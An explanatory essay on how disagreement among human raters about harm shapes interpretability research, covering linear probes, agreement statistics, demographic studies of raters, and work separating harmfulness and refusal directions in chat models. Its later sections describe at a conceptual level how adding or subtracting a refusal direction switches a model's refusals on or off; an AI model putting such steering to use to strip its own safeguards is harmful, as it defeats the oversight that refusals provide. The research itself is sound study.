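# Disagreement about what is harmful, and what interpretability can search for

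## From a rater's label to a claim about a model's internals

Interpretability is the study of what neural networks learn and how they produce their outputs. Developers choose a language model's training data and procedure, but nobody writes down the rules that the finished model follows, and its billions of numbers come with no explanation of what they mean. Interpretability researchers examine those numbers directly, many with safety in mind. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) describe a common hope that understanding how a model works internally will make dangerous behaviour easier to detect and control.

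A researcher who wants to know whether a model represents harmful content needs examples of harmful content. These come from raters, people who label texts or images, for instance as safe or unsafe. Raters often disagree about harm, and in recognisable patterns, which affects what a researcher can claim to have found inside a model.

### Activations, probes and directions

A language model breaks text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. Each layer computes a list of numbers, called activations, for each token. GPT-2 medium, a small model from 2019 that is still used in experiments, has 24 layers and 1,024 activations per token at each layer. Treating these activations as coordinates makes each token a point in a space with 1,024 dimensions, and a direction is a line through that space. Many interpretability researchers assume that concepts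 correspond to directions, so that the further a point lies along the line for French, for example, the more French the text is.

A probe is a small classifier that predicts a label from activations. The simplest kind, the linear probe, is one formula:

P(unsafe) = sigmoid(w·h + b)

Here h is the list of activations for a text, for example the average over all its tokens, and w is a list with one weight per activation. The product w·h multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the results. The constant b shifts this total, and the sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e^(−z)), turns any number z into a value between 0 and 1. For example, if h = (2, −1), w = (0.9, 0.3) and b = −0.5, the total is 1.8 − 0.3 − 0.5 = 1. The sigmoid of 1 is about 0.73, so the probe gives this text about a 73 percent chance of carrying the label "unsafe".

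To train the probe, a researcher runs thousands of labelled texts through the model and records the activations, h, for each one. Training changes only w and b, not the model. For each text, the training program compares the probe's output p with the label y, which is 1 for unsafe and 0 for safe, and moves w by a small multiple of (y − p)h. If the label is 1 and the output is 0.73, w shifts a little towards h, and the next text with similar activations gets a higher score. After enough rounds, w settles into a direction learned from the labelled examples.

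Probing flourished between 2016 and 2019, when researchers used it mainly to look for facts about language, such as the grammatical category of a word or the length of a sentence. The labels for sentence length were hardly in doubt, since anyone can count words. Even so, a probe can pick up information that the model never uses, and Barez and colleagues warn that the field has to think carefully about what the presence of information in a network implies.

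Researchers can also find patterns in a model's activations first and label them afterwards. They use a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns, without any labels, to rebuild the model's activations from a small number of recurring patterns called features. Researchers then name each feature by looking at the texts in which it is active, so human judgement enters at the naming stage.

In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) point out that researchers use "feature" both for a component inside the network and for the property in the world that it stands for. Philosophers call the component the vehicle and the property the content, and on their account a representation's function is to encode information and so drive behaviour. "The model represents harmfulness" is therefore a stronger claim than "a probe can predict the label".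 It implies that the model uses the direction the probe finds, and that the direction's content is harmfulness rather than something that tends to accompany it, such as rude words.

### One reply, five raters

In an invented case, a user asks a chatbot how to lose weight quickly before a wedding. The reply describes a five-day water fast, with notes on salt and a sentence advising the user to see a doctor first. Five raters label the reply safe or unsafe, and three choose unsafe. Of the two who choose safe, one thinks adults may fast if they want to, and the other thinks the advice to see a doctor is enough. The form has no space for reasons, so the researchers receive only the five labels.

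The researchers store only the majority label, "unsafe", so their data doesn't distinguish this reply from one that all five raters labeled unsafe. They could have stored all five votes, or at least the share who chose "unsafe", 0.6.

Then the researchers train the probe. Suppose that the reply's activations are the (2, −1) of the example above, so the probe currently outputs 0.73. The majority label sets y to 1, so training raises the output, whereas the vote share would set y to 0.6, and training would lower it. The same five answers can therefore move w in opposite directions, depending on how they are turned into a label. One reply has little effect among thousands, and if dissent were random, much of its effect would average out. But if the same kind of rater keeps dissenting about the same kind of reply, the effect persists, and w ends up separating replies the way the majority does.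 The researchers trained only one probe, though they could have trained a separate one for each group of raters and compared the directions.

The researchers then run the probe on labelled replies they had set aside and count how often its output matches the label. They may also report AUROC, the chance that the probe scores a randomly chosen unsafe reply above a randomly chosen safe one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. Both measures use the stored label as the correct answer, so if the probe's output for the fasting reply is "safe", the researchers record an error, although two of the five raters would have agreed with it. They could have compared the probe's scores with the vote shares instead.

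The researchers then publish a paper in which they report 90 percent accuracy and write that the model "represents harmfulness". It would be more accurate to write that the model's activations contain a direction that predicts when most of their five raters will tick "unsafe" on their form. Readers of the paper cannot tell that the raters sometimes disagreed.

All of this can be avoided, and there is some evidence that classifiers do better when they are trained on the raters' votes instead of the majority label. Wulczyn, Thain and Dixon (2016), in *Ex Machina*, collected about ten answers on each of 115,737 Wikipedia comments to find out which ones contained personal attacks. They trained their classifiers once on majority labels and once on vote shares, so that a comment which seven of ten raters considered an attack went in as 0.7 instead of 1. Training on vote shares gave better results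 in all four comparisons. It improved predictions of the majority's answer by only 0.1 to 0.9 points of AUROC on a scale of 100. The gain was larger for predicting how many raters would object: for the best classifier, the rank correlation with the raters' vote shares rose from 0.59 to 0.68. Training on vote shares also makes the output an estimate of the fraction of raters who would see an attack, instead of the probability that most of them would. These classifiers worked on strings of letters and words, not on a model's activations, so the result applies to probes only by analogy.

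Disagreement can also be removed before raters' labels are combined. Wulczyn and colleagues tried several phrasings of their question on 1,000 comments and kept the one that produced the most agreement. They also removed raters who scored below 70 percent on a set of test questions. This excluded only about the worst 2 percent, and no doubt some of them were careless, but such a test can also exclude attentive raters who have an unusual idea of what an attack is.

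### Putting a number on agreement

People who collect labels usually report how far their raters agreed. Raw percentages mislead here, because two raters who mostly tick "safe" will often match by luck. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two raters label 100 replies. Both label 20 of them "unsafe" and 60 "safe", and they split on the other 20, ten each way. Observed agreement is 0.80. Each rater labels 30 percent of the replies "unsafe", so by chance both would choose "unsafe" on 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09 of the replies and "safe" on 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49, for a total of 0.58. Kappa is (0.80 − 0.58) / (1 − 0.58), or 0.52. Now suppose both label 80 replies "safe" and split on the other 20, again ten each way. They still agree on 80 percent of the replies, but they never label the same reply "unsafe", and kappa drops to −0.11.

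Cohen's kappa compares two raters. Krippendorff's alpha works for any number of raters and allows missing labels, which suits crowd work, where no one labels everything. Alpha is 1 minus the ratio of the observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. For the first version of the example, alpha is 0.53, almost the same as kappa. Because alpha compares answers in pairs, it reflects how divided a three-to-two vote is. Five raters make ten pairs, and six of those pairs disagree on the fasting reply.

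On both scales, 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. A common rule of thumb is that labels with an alpha below 0.667 don't support even tentative conclusions. Wulczyn and colleagues obtained 0.45 for personal attacks and considered that normal for crowd studies of online abuse. Bored raters and attentive raters who hold different opinions can both produce an alpha of 0.45, so the figure doesn't reveal the cause of the disagreement.

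### The Jigsaw comments and the "toxic vectors"

Researchers have done the same with real data. Jigsaw, a sister company of Google, asked 5,000 crowd-workers to rate about 160,000 comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages for toxicity, and the labels were then used in a public contest on Kaggle, a site for machine-learning competitions. *Toxic Comment Classification Challenge Kaggle Competition*, a copy of the contest's overview, defines a toxic comment as one that is "rude, disrespectful or otherwise likely to make someone leave a discussion". Applying this definition partly means predicting what other people will do, and each rater has to imagine who the "someone" is.

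The rating form probably offered more choices than yes and no. Goyal, Rosen and colleagues (2022), in *Is Your Toxicity My Toxicity?*, reused a template from earlier toxicity research to rate a different set of comments, and their raters could choose "very toxic", "toxic", "unsure" or "not toxic". In the contest data, each comment has a 0 or a 1, which records whether the majority of raters applied the label, according to the catalogue entry for TensorFlow's *wikipedia_toxicity_subtypes*.

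A more detailed companion release, *Wikipedia Talk Labels*, covers over 100,000 comments, each labeled by several raters, and includes some demographic data about every rater. Jigsaw also published the individual answers for a later collection of news comments. According to VentureBeat's *Jigsaw releases data set to spur development of AI*, the idea was that if seven out of ten raters found a comment toxic, a model could learn to predict a 70 percent chance that someone would find it toxic.

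Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024) used the two-way labels in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms* to study how direct preference optimization (DPO), which adjusts a model with pairs of preferred and rejected texts, makes GPT-2 medium less toxic. They trained a linear probe on the model's last-layer activations, averaged over tokens, and it matched the label on 94 percent of held-out comments. They then searched the model's weights for vectors that point in nearly the same direction as the probe and called the 128 closest toxic vectors. The words that these vectors make more likely include swear words and sexual terms, but one vector mainly promotes milder words such as "delusional", "hypocritical" and "arrogant".

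Besides measuring the probe's accuracy, Lee and colleagues subtracted its direction from the model's activations during writing. The average toxicity score of the model's output on provocative prompts fell from 0.453 to 0.245. This is evidence that the direction has an effect inside the model, which accuracy alone could not show, but it is weaker evidence about what the direction represents. The toxicity scores came from Perspective API, an automated detector that Jigsaw developed with another Google team. The researchers also used the probe to steer the model when producing the toxic half of their 24,576 training pairs for DPO. The search target, the training data and the evaluation therefore all relied on much the same notion of toxicity, and a rater who had disagreed with the majority about the original comments could not have influenced any of them.

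In *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*, the main challenge to this work, Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024) repeated the analysis on four models, using the same Jigsaw labels and the sigmoid formula given above. All four probes were more than 91 percent accurate. They found that the units Lee and colleagues had singled out account for only 2.5 to 24 percent of DPO's effect, depending on the model. The rest comes from small shifts across the whole network. This corrects the account of where toxicity is located in a model and how training suppresses it, but keeps the same definition of toxicity. Both teams report 561,808 labelled comments, while TensorFlow's copy of the contest data has 223,549, so it is hard to establish exactly whose ratings were used to train the probes.

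Pachinger, Goldzycher and colleagues (2025), in *A Disaggregated Dataset on English Offensiveness Containing Spans*, illustrate how a majority label can hide ambiguity. They collected new ratings for 1,983 of the Jigsaw comments, mostly from five people each, under a narrower definition that counts insults and incitement to hatred or violence. They then read 60 comments that raters had labelled "toxic" by three votes to two, the same split as the fasting reply, and found subjective elements in 46. One comment told another Wikipedia user that "your edits are trolling, are uncivil, and are ridiculous", and readers could disagree about whether that insults the person or only the edits. Only seven of the 60 were clear insults or incitement that the two dissenters had missed. The team deliberately left out the most severe comments, so the Jigsaw data as a whole is probably less ambiguous than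 this sample.

### A search needs a question with an answer

Researchers can search a network with tools such as probes and sparse autoencoders. They also hand parts of the search to language models, which can suggest what a component does and test the suggestion far faster than a person could. Someone has to be able to check the answers any of these tools give. If the question is whether a text is in French, a researcher can run a thousand texts through the model and any French speaker can mark the results. The question of whether a reply is harmful may have no answer that can be checked this way. If one tool classes the fasting reply as harmful and another classes it as harmless, some raters agree with each result, and nobody can mark either one wrong without first choosing between the raters.

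A more capable search tool only finds a closer match to the labels researchers supply, so it does not resolve disagreement about what is harmful. If researchers use a language model to produce the labels, that model's standard replaces the raters'. Yang and colleagues did this on a small scale when they used OpenAI's GPT-4o to decide which words counted as toxic.

There are four main views on how to proceed:

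- On view one, a single shared concept of harm is good enough, because most cases are clearer than the fasting reply and a majority label is a tolerable guide to the rest.
- On view two, researchers should look for several concepts of harm, since the three raters and the two may each be applying a consistent standard that a separate probe could pick up.
- On view three, they should replace "harmful" with narrower questions that raters can settle, such as whether a reply recommends going without food for more than a day.
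- On view four, they should write a standard down and let a language model apply it to every text, which would at least make the labels consistent.

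## How much raters disagree about harm, and along which lines

Disputes like the one over the fasting reply affect a probe most when they are common and the same kinds of raters keep dissenting. Several teams have measured how often raters disagree and whether those who disagree differ in race, gender, country or beliefs.

### A hundred raters per conversation

Most safety datasets have three to five raters per text, too few to compare groups. Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023), in *DICES Dataset*, used over a hundred. They selected 350 conversations, each up to five turns long, in which people had tried to provoke a chatbot into an unsafe answer. They recruited 123 people in the United States, aiming for a balance of age groups and of racial or ethnic groups, and each person judged the chatbot's last reply in all 350 conversations. The team later removed 19 raters whose work looked careless,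 for example because they had finished suspiciously fast. The remaining 104 were 57 women and 47 men, with 13 to 25 people in each of five racial or ethnic groups. Nearly half belonged to the youngest of three generations.

The rating form had 16 safety questions on topics such as harmful content, unfair bias and misinformation. If a rater answered "yes" to any of them, Aroyo and colleagues counted that rater's rating of the conversation as "unsafe". By this rule, just over 60 percent of the 36,400 ratings were "safe", 33 percent "unsafe" and 6 percent "unsure".

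The DICES raters agreed only a little more than chance would produce. If they had agreed fully, nearly all of them would have rated the same third or so of the conversations unsafe. *Modeling Annotator Disagreement with Demographic-Aware Experts and Synthetic Perspectives* (2025), which compares several datasets, gives an alpha of 0.24 for DICES and 0.27 for a much larger collection of toxicity ratings. Wulczyn and colleagues reported 0.45 for personal attacks. The choice of conversations probably lowers agreement in DICES, since people who bait a chatbot get many borderline replies. The scoring rule may lower it too, because one unusual worry is enough for a conversation to count as unsafe.

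Each conversation also has a label from a trust and safety specialist, which five other specialists checked. This label differs from the majority vote of the ordinary raters in 34 percent of the conversations. The specialists called the conversation unsafe and the majority called it safe in 30 percent of all conversations, and the reverse happened in 4 percent. A researcher who trained one probe on the specialists' labels and another on the majority's would therefore be using different labels for about a third of the conversations.

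### Race, gender and the people a text is about

In *GRASP*, Prabhakaran, Homan and colleagues (2024) looked for group differences among the 104 raters. For each group, they divided the agreement among its members by the agreement between members and everyone else. A ratio above 1 means that members agree more with one another than with outsiders. To see which ratios could have arisen by chance, they repeatedly shuffled the demographic profiles among the raters and recalculated the ratios.

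Neither age nor gender made a significant difference on its own. Among the racial and ethnic groups, only Latine raters had a ratio that differed significantly from 1, at 1.14. Larger differences appeared when the team combined race with gender. The ratio was 1.26 for White men, 1.20 for Latine women and 1.13 for Black women, but 0.75 for White women and 0.54 for Asian women. Of these, only the result for White men remained significant after correction for multiple comparisons, and the data included only nine White men. They chose "safe" over "unsafe" by almost three to one, compared with about two to one among all raters.

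The ratio of 0.54 means that Asian women agreed with one another about half as much as they agreed with everybody else. The category may be too broad. In the chatbot safety ratings analyzed in *Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety* (2023), South Asian women were more likely than White raters to call a conversation unsafe, and East Asian women were less likely. Race had no effect on its own there either. It mattered only in combination with gender or the severity of the harm.

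A rater's group might matter more when a text is about that group. Goyal and colleagues compared three pools of US raters: African American, LGBTQ, and a control pool who were neither. Five people from each pool rated each of 25,500 news comments, two-thirds of which the team had picked because they mentioned one of the two groups. On a four-point toxicity scale, the African American and LGBTQ pools' averages each differed from the control pool's by a point or more on about 12 percent of the comments. Some gaps of that size would appear between any two sets of five people, but 71 percent of the comments with large gaps mentioned identity, compared with about half of the comments on which the averages matched exactly.

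These gaps ran in both directions and almost cancelled out, so comparing only the pools' overall strictness would suggest that they hardly differed. The control pool's odds of calling a comment toxic were 0.957 times those of the LGBTQ pool and 0.986 times those of the African American pool. Only the difference from the LGBTQ pool was statistically significant.

*ModelCitizens* (Suvarna, Chance and colleagues, 2025) extended the comparison to eight groups. Its 828 US raters rated 6,822 machine-generated posts. For each post, three members of the group it was about and three outsiders rated how toxic it would be to that group. Members and outsiders disagreed on 27.5 percent of the posts. Outsiders gave higher toxicity ratings than members to posts about Black people, LGBTQ+ people and women, but lower ratings to posts about Asian people. For posts about Latino, Mexican and Muslim people, outsiders'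 ratings were too high about as often as they were too low, compared with members' ratings.

The question required outsiders to guess how other people would react, while members could consult their own reactions. Even so, the result for Black people resembles one in Goyal and colleagues' data. Among the comments on which the African American and control pools disagreed most, the control pool considered 7.2 percent toxic and the African American pool 4.5 percent. Outsiders do not always overestimate harm to a group, as the ratings of posts about Asian people show. Membership did not produce agreement either, since alpha for the ModelCitizens ratings ranged only from 0.30 for posts about LGBTQ+ people to 0.47 for posts about women.

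### Beliefs and politics

Members of the same demographic group can hold very different beliefs, and these beliefs often predict ratings better than group membership does. In *Annotators with Attitudes* (2021), Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues had 641 people in the United States rate 15 posts and then answer questions about their identity and attitudes. Five of the posts were anti-Black, five contained harmless swearing, and five were inoffensive posts in African American English, a dialect that toxicity detectors often flag by mistake.

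People who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs tended to rate the anti-Black posts as less racist (a correlation of −0.57). These ratings also correlated with conservative politics (−0.44) and with the belief that hate speech does harm (0.53). Squaring a correlation gives the share of variation that two measures have in common, so racist beliefs account for about a third of the variation in the ratings and politics for about a fifth. Gender accounts for only about 3 percent, with women's ratings averaging 0.34 standard deviations higher than men's. Black and White raters did not differ significantly in how racist they found the posts, although Black raters found them slightly more offensive (3.85 versus 3.59 out of 5).

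These correlations are unusually high, partly because Sap and colleagues chose the posts to bring out such differences. They also averaged each person's ratings over five posts, which removes some of the randomness in single answers. In their second study, which was closer to ordinary labelling, 173 people rated 571 posts, with six ratings per post. Raters' racist beliefs and their views about the harm of hate speech still predicted how racist they found the anti-Black posts, but their politics, gender and race no longer had a significant effect.

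Across the two studies, conservative raters and those with high scores for racist beliefs were more lenient towards anti-Black posts but stricter towards posts in African American English. Conservatives also rated swearing as more toxic. A researcher could not correct for these differences by adding a constant to all their ratings, because the ratings are too low on some posts and too high on others.

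### Raters in 21 countries

Davani, Díaz and colleagues (2023), in *Disentangling Perceptions of Offensiveness*, recruited about 4,300 people from 21 countries, grouped into eight cultural regions. Each person rated the offensiveness of 35 English comments on a five-point scale, then completed a questionnaire about six kinds of moral concern. The comments were drawn from a set of 4,554 taken from two Jigsaw collections, including the Wikipedia comments from the Kaggle contest.

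Average ratings differed significantly between 25 of the 28 pairs of regions. The differences remained when the team controlled for age, gender or social status, and when raters worked from a written definition. But they were not large, with averages on a scale from 0 to 4 ranging from 0.80 in Oceania and in the Sinosphere, the region that includes China, to 1.19 in the Arab countries. Ratings within each of these regions had a standard deviation between 1.2 and 1.5, although part of that spread comes from differences between the comments. China had the lowest average of any country, below 0.6, but its raters were also unusual in age, with more than two-thirds between 30 and 50.

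Two moral concerns partly explained the differences between regions: care (avoiding emotional and physical harm to others) and purity (avoiding bodily and spiritual contamination). Within each country, too, raters rated comments 0.14 points more offensive for each point their care score was above the national average, and 0.05 points more offensive for each point their purity score was.

A country's average care score had no significant effect. Davani and colleagues take this as a sign that individual outlook matters more, but such an effect is hard to detect with only 21 countries, and the country-level estimate for care (0.27) was larger than the individual one. The individual effect is also modest. A person two points above the national average on care would rate comments about 0.28 points higher, less than the gap between the strictest and most lenient regions. The questionnaire probably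 misses most of what makes one person's ratings differ from another's.

Prabhakaran and colleagues applied their ratio to the same ratings and found that in six of the eight regions, people agreed significantly more with others from their region than with outsiders. The difference remained significant after correction in North America, Western Europe and Sub-Saharan Africa. The highest ratio was 1.36, in Sub-Saharan Africa. But agreement was low within every region. The highest alpha was only 0.143, in North America. Most of the disagreement would therefore remain even if all the labels came from a single region.

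*Quantifying the Salience of Geo-Cultural Values for Pluralistic Safety Alignment* (Saakyan, Rastogi and Aroyo, 2026) estimates how often people from only one kind of culture object to something. The paper divides a well-known map of countries into quarters along two axes, one from traditional to secular values and the other from an emphasis on survival to an emphasis on self-expression. It searches existing datasets for items that most people in exactly one quarter would probably call unsafe. These made up 10.9 percent of the comments in the 21-country data and 13.1 percent of the conversations in a larger companion to DICES, which has raters in the United States and India.

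One such comment asked how many more decades the Roman Catholic Church would need "to wise up". All five raters from traditional, self-expressive countries found it offensive, and none of the eight from secular, self-expressive countries did. Groups this small are typical, since Saakyan and colleagues accepted as few as three raters per quarter. In most datasets, they counted any rating above "completely safe" as unsafe, and they required only that the pattern be more likely than not. Requiring a probability of 70 percent reduces the share of such items from about 10 percent to about 3 percent.

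### Borderline requests and single replies

Many datasets consist largely of clear cases, so Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) set out to collect borderline ones in *PLURIHARMS*. They had a language model write versions of 5,692 requests to an AI system at eleven levels of harmfulness, and selected 150, mostly from the middle levels. One hundred people then each scored all 150 from 0 to 100. Scores varied most for requests from the middle of the scale to fairly near its harmful end. For example, raters disagreed about a request that asked which objects the academic literature documents most often in cases of self-harm.

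The content of a request predicted its score much better than the traits of the person scoring it. Raters gave higher scores to requests involving harm to children, self-harm or crime, and lower scores to those involving psychological or social harm. Scores were also higher from raters who had encountered more toxicity online or used social media more often, and lower from men, liberals and people with more education. Race, religion, income and sexual orientation did not predict scores on their own, but race, sexual orientation and political affiliation slightly changed how much weight raters gave to harm to children. Such interactions between a rater's traits and the type of harm make people disagree about particular requests, whereas a trait that raises all of a person's scores equally does not change how that person ranks the requests.

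Liberals gave lower scores here, although in Sap and colleagues' first study they found anti-Black posts more offensive than conservatives did. Conservatives in that research were stricter about swearing and African American English, so there is no reason to expect one political side to be stricter about everything.

Raters can also agree about which kinds of harm are worse and still disagree about individual texts. In *DisaBench*, a study of harm to disabled people by Kim, Tanase and Mallon (2026), four raters with personal experience of disability each rated the harmfulness of 175 prompts from 1 to 5. The raters' average scores put twelve categories of harm in almost the same order, with a rank correlation of 0.99, but one rater's median rating was 2 and another's was 4. Kim and colleagues also report that each rater's highest-rated categories matched that person's own disability experience,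 which is hard to reconcile with nearly identical rankings.

The researchers then collected 525 replies to these prompts from three language models, and two of the four raters labelled each reply harmful or safe. Kappa averaged only 0.31 and ranged from 0.10 to 0.72. Agreement was highest for physical harm and stereotyping. It was close to chance for pity (kappa 0.09) and also poor for erasure, which means ignoring a relevant disability. The gap between these figures and the 0.99 for the rankings is smaller than it looks, because the rankings rest on averages over at least ten prompts, in which many individual quirks cancel out, and because they ignore differences in strictness that affect harmful-or-safe labels.

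Still, a probe learns from labels on single texts, and the two raters disagreed about 143 of the replies (27.2 percent). A fifth rater settled these cases, calling 57 harmful and 86 safe. That raised the number of harmful replies from about 67 to about 124, so nearly half of the final "harmful" labels depended on this rater's vote.

### How much group membership explains

Several studies report how much of the variation in ratings is associated with raters' groups. They include the work on 21 countries and on borderline requests, Saakyan and colleagues' reanalysis of eight safety datasets, and *Assessing the Reliability of LLMs Annotations in the Context of Demographic Bias* (2025), which analyzes sexism labels for tweets.

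| Study | Source of variation | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Davani and colleagues | Differences between individuals | 39.5% of all variance |
| | Country | 2.9% of all variance |
| | Region | 0.7% of all variance |
| Li and colleagues | Features of the request | 27.3% of all variance |
| | Raters' demographic and psychological traits | 2.3% of all variance, or 6.9% with combinations of traits |
| Saakyan and colleagues | Age, gender and, where known, ethnicity | 5.25% of the variance between raters, on average |
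| | Cultural zone | 5.08% of the variance between raters, on average |
| *Assessing the Reliability of LLMs Annotations in the Context of Demographic Bias* | Differences between tweets | 92% of all variance |
| | Demographics and unexplained variation together | 8% of all variance |

Saakyan and colleagues' percentages look larger than the others partly because they are shares of the variance between raters alone, which excludes differences between texts. In the 21-country data, cultural zone accounted for 5.2 percent of that variance. If differences between individuals make up about 40 percent of all variance, as Davani and colleagues estimate, this is roughly 2 percent of the total, close to their figure for countries. The share for cultural zone also varied widely around its average of 5.08 percent. It was 0.4 percent in a set of toxic posts and 18.4 percent in a set of generated images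 that people from different countries had rated for stereotypes.

In the sexism data, demographics must explain less than 8 percent of the variation, because that figure also includes all the variation the analysis could not explain. Ethnicity had a significant effect, but gender and age did not. Even so, the majority label among women differed from the majority label among men for about a quarter of the tweets, so similar averages again hid differences over particular texts.

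Studies also reach different conclusions because they treat repeated ratings by one person differently. When 100 people rate 150 requests each, they produce 15,000 ratings, but the effect of education must still be estimated from only 100 people. A few strict raters who happen to have little education can make education look important. A statistical model can guard against this by giving each rater a baseline level of strictness. When Li and colleagues tested raters' traits, their model included a baseline for each request but not for each rater, so some of the traits they found significant may reflect a few individuals in their sample.

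In *Who and What?*, Maurer, Linde and Lapesa (2026) gave each rater and each text its own baseline in four datasets of hateful, toxic or offensive language. In two of the datasets, no rater characteristic had a clear effect on its own. Earlier researchers had found demographic effects in one of these two, and Maurer and colleagues suspect that the rater baselines explain the difference. In the 21-country data, only the moral concern with care had a consistent effect on its own. But their method is designed to shrink small and uncertain effects towards zero, so these results are evidence only against large, general effects of group membership.

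Some combinations of rater traits and content did clearly affect ratings. For example, hateful words raised older people's ratings more than younger people's, and there were signs that women rated posts with slurs about prostitution as more offensive than men did. But these patterns were not very stable. When Maurer and colleagues randomly split the raters of the 21-country study into two demographically similar halves, only about half of the effects appeared in both.

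In *Beyond Demographics*, Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025) trained a language model to predict individual ratings in five datasets, including DICES. For raters who were not in the training data, adding age, gender, race and education did not improve its predictions over the text alone.

Raters from different groups can disagree sharply over a few texts even when group membership explains little of the variation overall, because the shares in the table are averages over whole datasets and most comments are not about the Catholic Church. A probe trained on majority labels could therefore match the judgments of traditional and secular raters about equally well on most texts, but consistently match one group better on texts about religion.

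## View one: a single shared concept of harm is good enough

Researchers who look for a concept of harm inside a language model usually work with one label per text. They can accept that raters disagree and still hold that almost anyone would judge the worst texts harmful, and that a direction learned from those texts is good enough to search with.

### The case for ordinary labels

Hardly anyone thinks a chatbot should write sexual stories about children or a virus that deletes files, and a developer has the most to lose by missing requests like these. Even for borderline requests like those in Li and colleagues' study, judgments of harm seem to depend more on the content of the request than on who is reading it. The DisaBench raters also largely agreed on which categories of harm are worse.

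Combining several raters' answers removes many careless errors. If five raters each give the right answer 80 percent of the time and make their mistakes independently, their majority is right about 94 percent of the time. This result may not hold for disputes over harm, where there may be no right answer and raters may share the same mistakes.

Random errors that survive the vote do little damage to a direction. Many researchers skip the step-by-step training of a probe and simply take the average activations of the harmful texts, H, and subtract the average activations of the harmless ones, N. Suppose that there are equally many texts of each kind and that a share e of the labels in each group is wrong at random. On average, the researcher then computes:

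[(1 − e)H + eN] − [(1 − e)N + eH] = (1 − 2e)(H − N)

If 10 percent of the labels are wrong at random, the resulting vector is 20 percent shorter but points the same way. Errors concentrated on one subject, such as dieting, would change its direction.

A direction ranks texts by harmfulness, and whoever runs the detector chooses the cut-off above which a text counts as harmful. A strict rater and a lenient one could therefore share a direction and set different cut-offs, as long as they would rank the same requests in the same order. This doesn't work for raters who would rank the requests differently.

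### Harmfulness or refusal?

View one assumes that the model has a concept of harm to find. Developers train chat models to refuse harmful requests, so a direction that separates harmful from harmless requests may only indicate whether the model is about to refuse. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) found a single direction for refusal in each of 13 open chat models. Adding it to a model's activations made the model refuse even harmless requests. Other researchers often took this direction to represent harmfulness as well. The difference between harmfulness and refusal matters for view one because refusals follow a company's policy, and people who agree about harm may still disagree about what a chatbot should refuse.

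The usual test data cannot distinguish between the two explanations, because models refuse most of the harmful requests in it and answer most of the harmless ones. In *RepBench* (2026), a refusal direction reached an AUROC of 1.0000 on JailbreakBench and 0.9987 on HarmBench, two standard collections of harmful requests, so a direction for harmfulness could hardly score higher.

Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, looked for requests where the model's response did not match the request's harmfulness. They sorted plain requests into four groups: harmful and refused, harmless and accepted, harmless and refused, and harmful and accepted.

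They recorded activations at the last token of the user's request and at the last token of the whole prompt, which ends with a few markers that the chat program adds to show that the user's turn is over. The model has processed the entire request by the first position, so any difference between the activations at the two positions comes from what it computes in between.

At each position, the refused harmful requests and the accepted harmless requests formed two clusters. The team then measured which cluster the requests in the other two groups were closer to.

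| Group | Closer cluster at the end of the request | Closer cluster at the end of the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful but accepted | Refused harmful | Accepted harmless |
| Harmless but refused | Accepted harmless | Refused harmful |

The activations grouped by harmfulness at the end of the request, but at the end of the prompt they grouped by what the model was about to do. Zhao and colleagues also tried neighbouring tokens, but only the last token of the request sorted both groups by harmfulness in every model they examined.

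*LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* acknowledges another possible explanation for the pattern at the end of the prompt. Activations there might still represent harmfulness, but wrongly, and the model might accept some harmful requests because it has misclassified them. The researchers had to intervene in the model to rule this out.

### Asking the model about a cake

Zhao and colleagues computed a harmfulness direction at the end of the request, by subtracting the centre of the harmless cluster from the centre of the harmful one, and a refusal direction at the end of the prompt. The cosine of the angle between two directions is 1 if they are parallel and 0 if they are perpendicular. In Llama 2, a chat model from Meta, they found a cosine of only about 0.1, an angle of about 84 degrees.

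Adding either direction to the activations of a harmless request made the model refuse it, so refusals alone could not show that the directions differ in meaning. The team needed a question that the model would answer "yes" if it recognised harm and "no" if it was merely refusing. They gave the model a user's request, asked whether the request could cause harm, and told it to reply "Certainly" if so and "No" otherwise.

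When a user wants to make a cake, the model answers "No". Adding the harmfulness direction changes the answer to "Certainly", but adding the refusal direction generally leaves it at "No". When a user wants to make a bomb, the model answers "Certainly". Either subtracting the harmfulness direction or adding the refusal direction changes this answer to "No".

The cake example is more informative. If the harmfulness direction were only another refusal direction, it would have kept the answer at "No". It doesn't simply push the model to agree either, because it makes the model refuse when nobody asks about harm. The bomb example is harder to interpret because "No" can mean that the request is harmless, but it can also be a refusal. Zhao and colleagues think the refusal direction produces refusal words without changing the model's assessment of the request.

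Zhao and colleagues describe their results in terms of the model's "belief" about harmfulness, but they measure which cluster a request's activations are closer to. They also used this measure as a detector, and report that it was particularly good at recognising harmless requests that the model refuses by mistake. The benchmark site Wizwand lists an accuracy of 93.9 percent for the detector on harmful requests from Sorry-Bench that the model had accepted. Using refusal as the detector would have missed all of these requests.

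### Results from other models

Several teams have since found a similar separation. *HARC* (2026) reports it in five model families. *Decided Upstream, Written Late* (2026) found that in every layer of a multilingual model, the activation change that accompanies a refusal is nearly perpendicular to the harm direction, with a cosine of at most 0.10. The model also detected harm in much the same way across languages. This similarity makes a search easier, but it is not evidence that speakers of those languages agree about what is harmful.

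*Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) instead compares the direction for refusal with the direction for moral judgment, measuring both at the token where the model starts its answer. The cosine between them was 0.10 in OLMo-3, 0.08 in Llama 3.1 and 0.32 in Qwen2.5. Activations at that token vary in only a few ways, so even unrelated directions can have a cosine of 0.41 or more, and none of these values is evidence of a link. The Qwen2.5 result is the least certain because it depends on how the activations are scaled.

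Separate directions can still influence each other. Reblitz-Richardson swapped parts of OLMo-3's activations between matched requests and found that its refusals depend on the harm direction but on little else in its moral representations. Llama 3.1's refusals depended on a wider range of moral content. So harmfulness can be an input to refusal and still be distinct from it.

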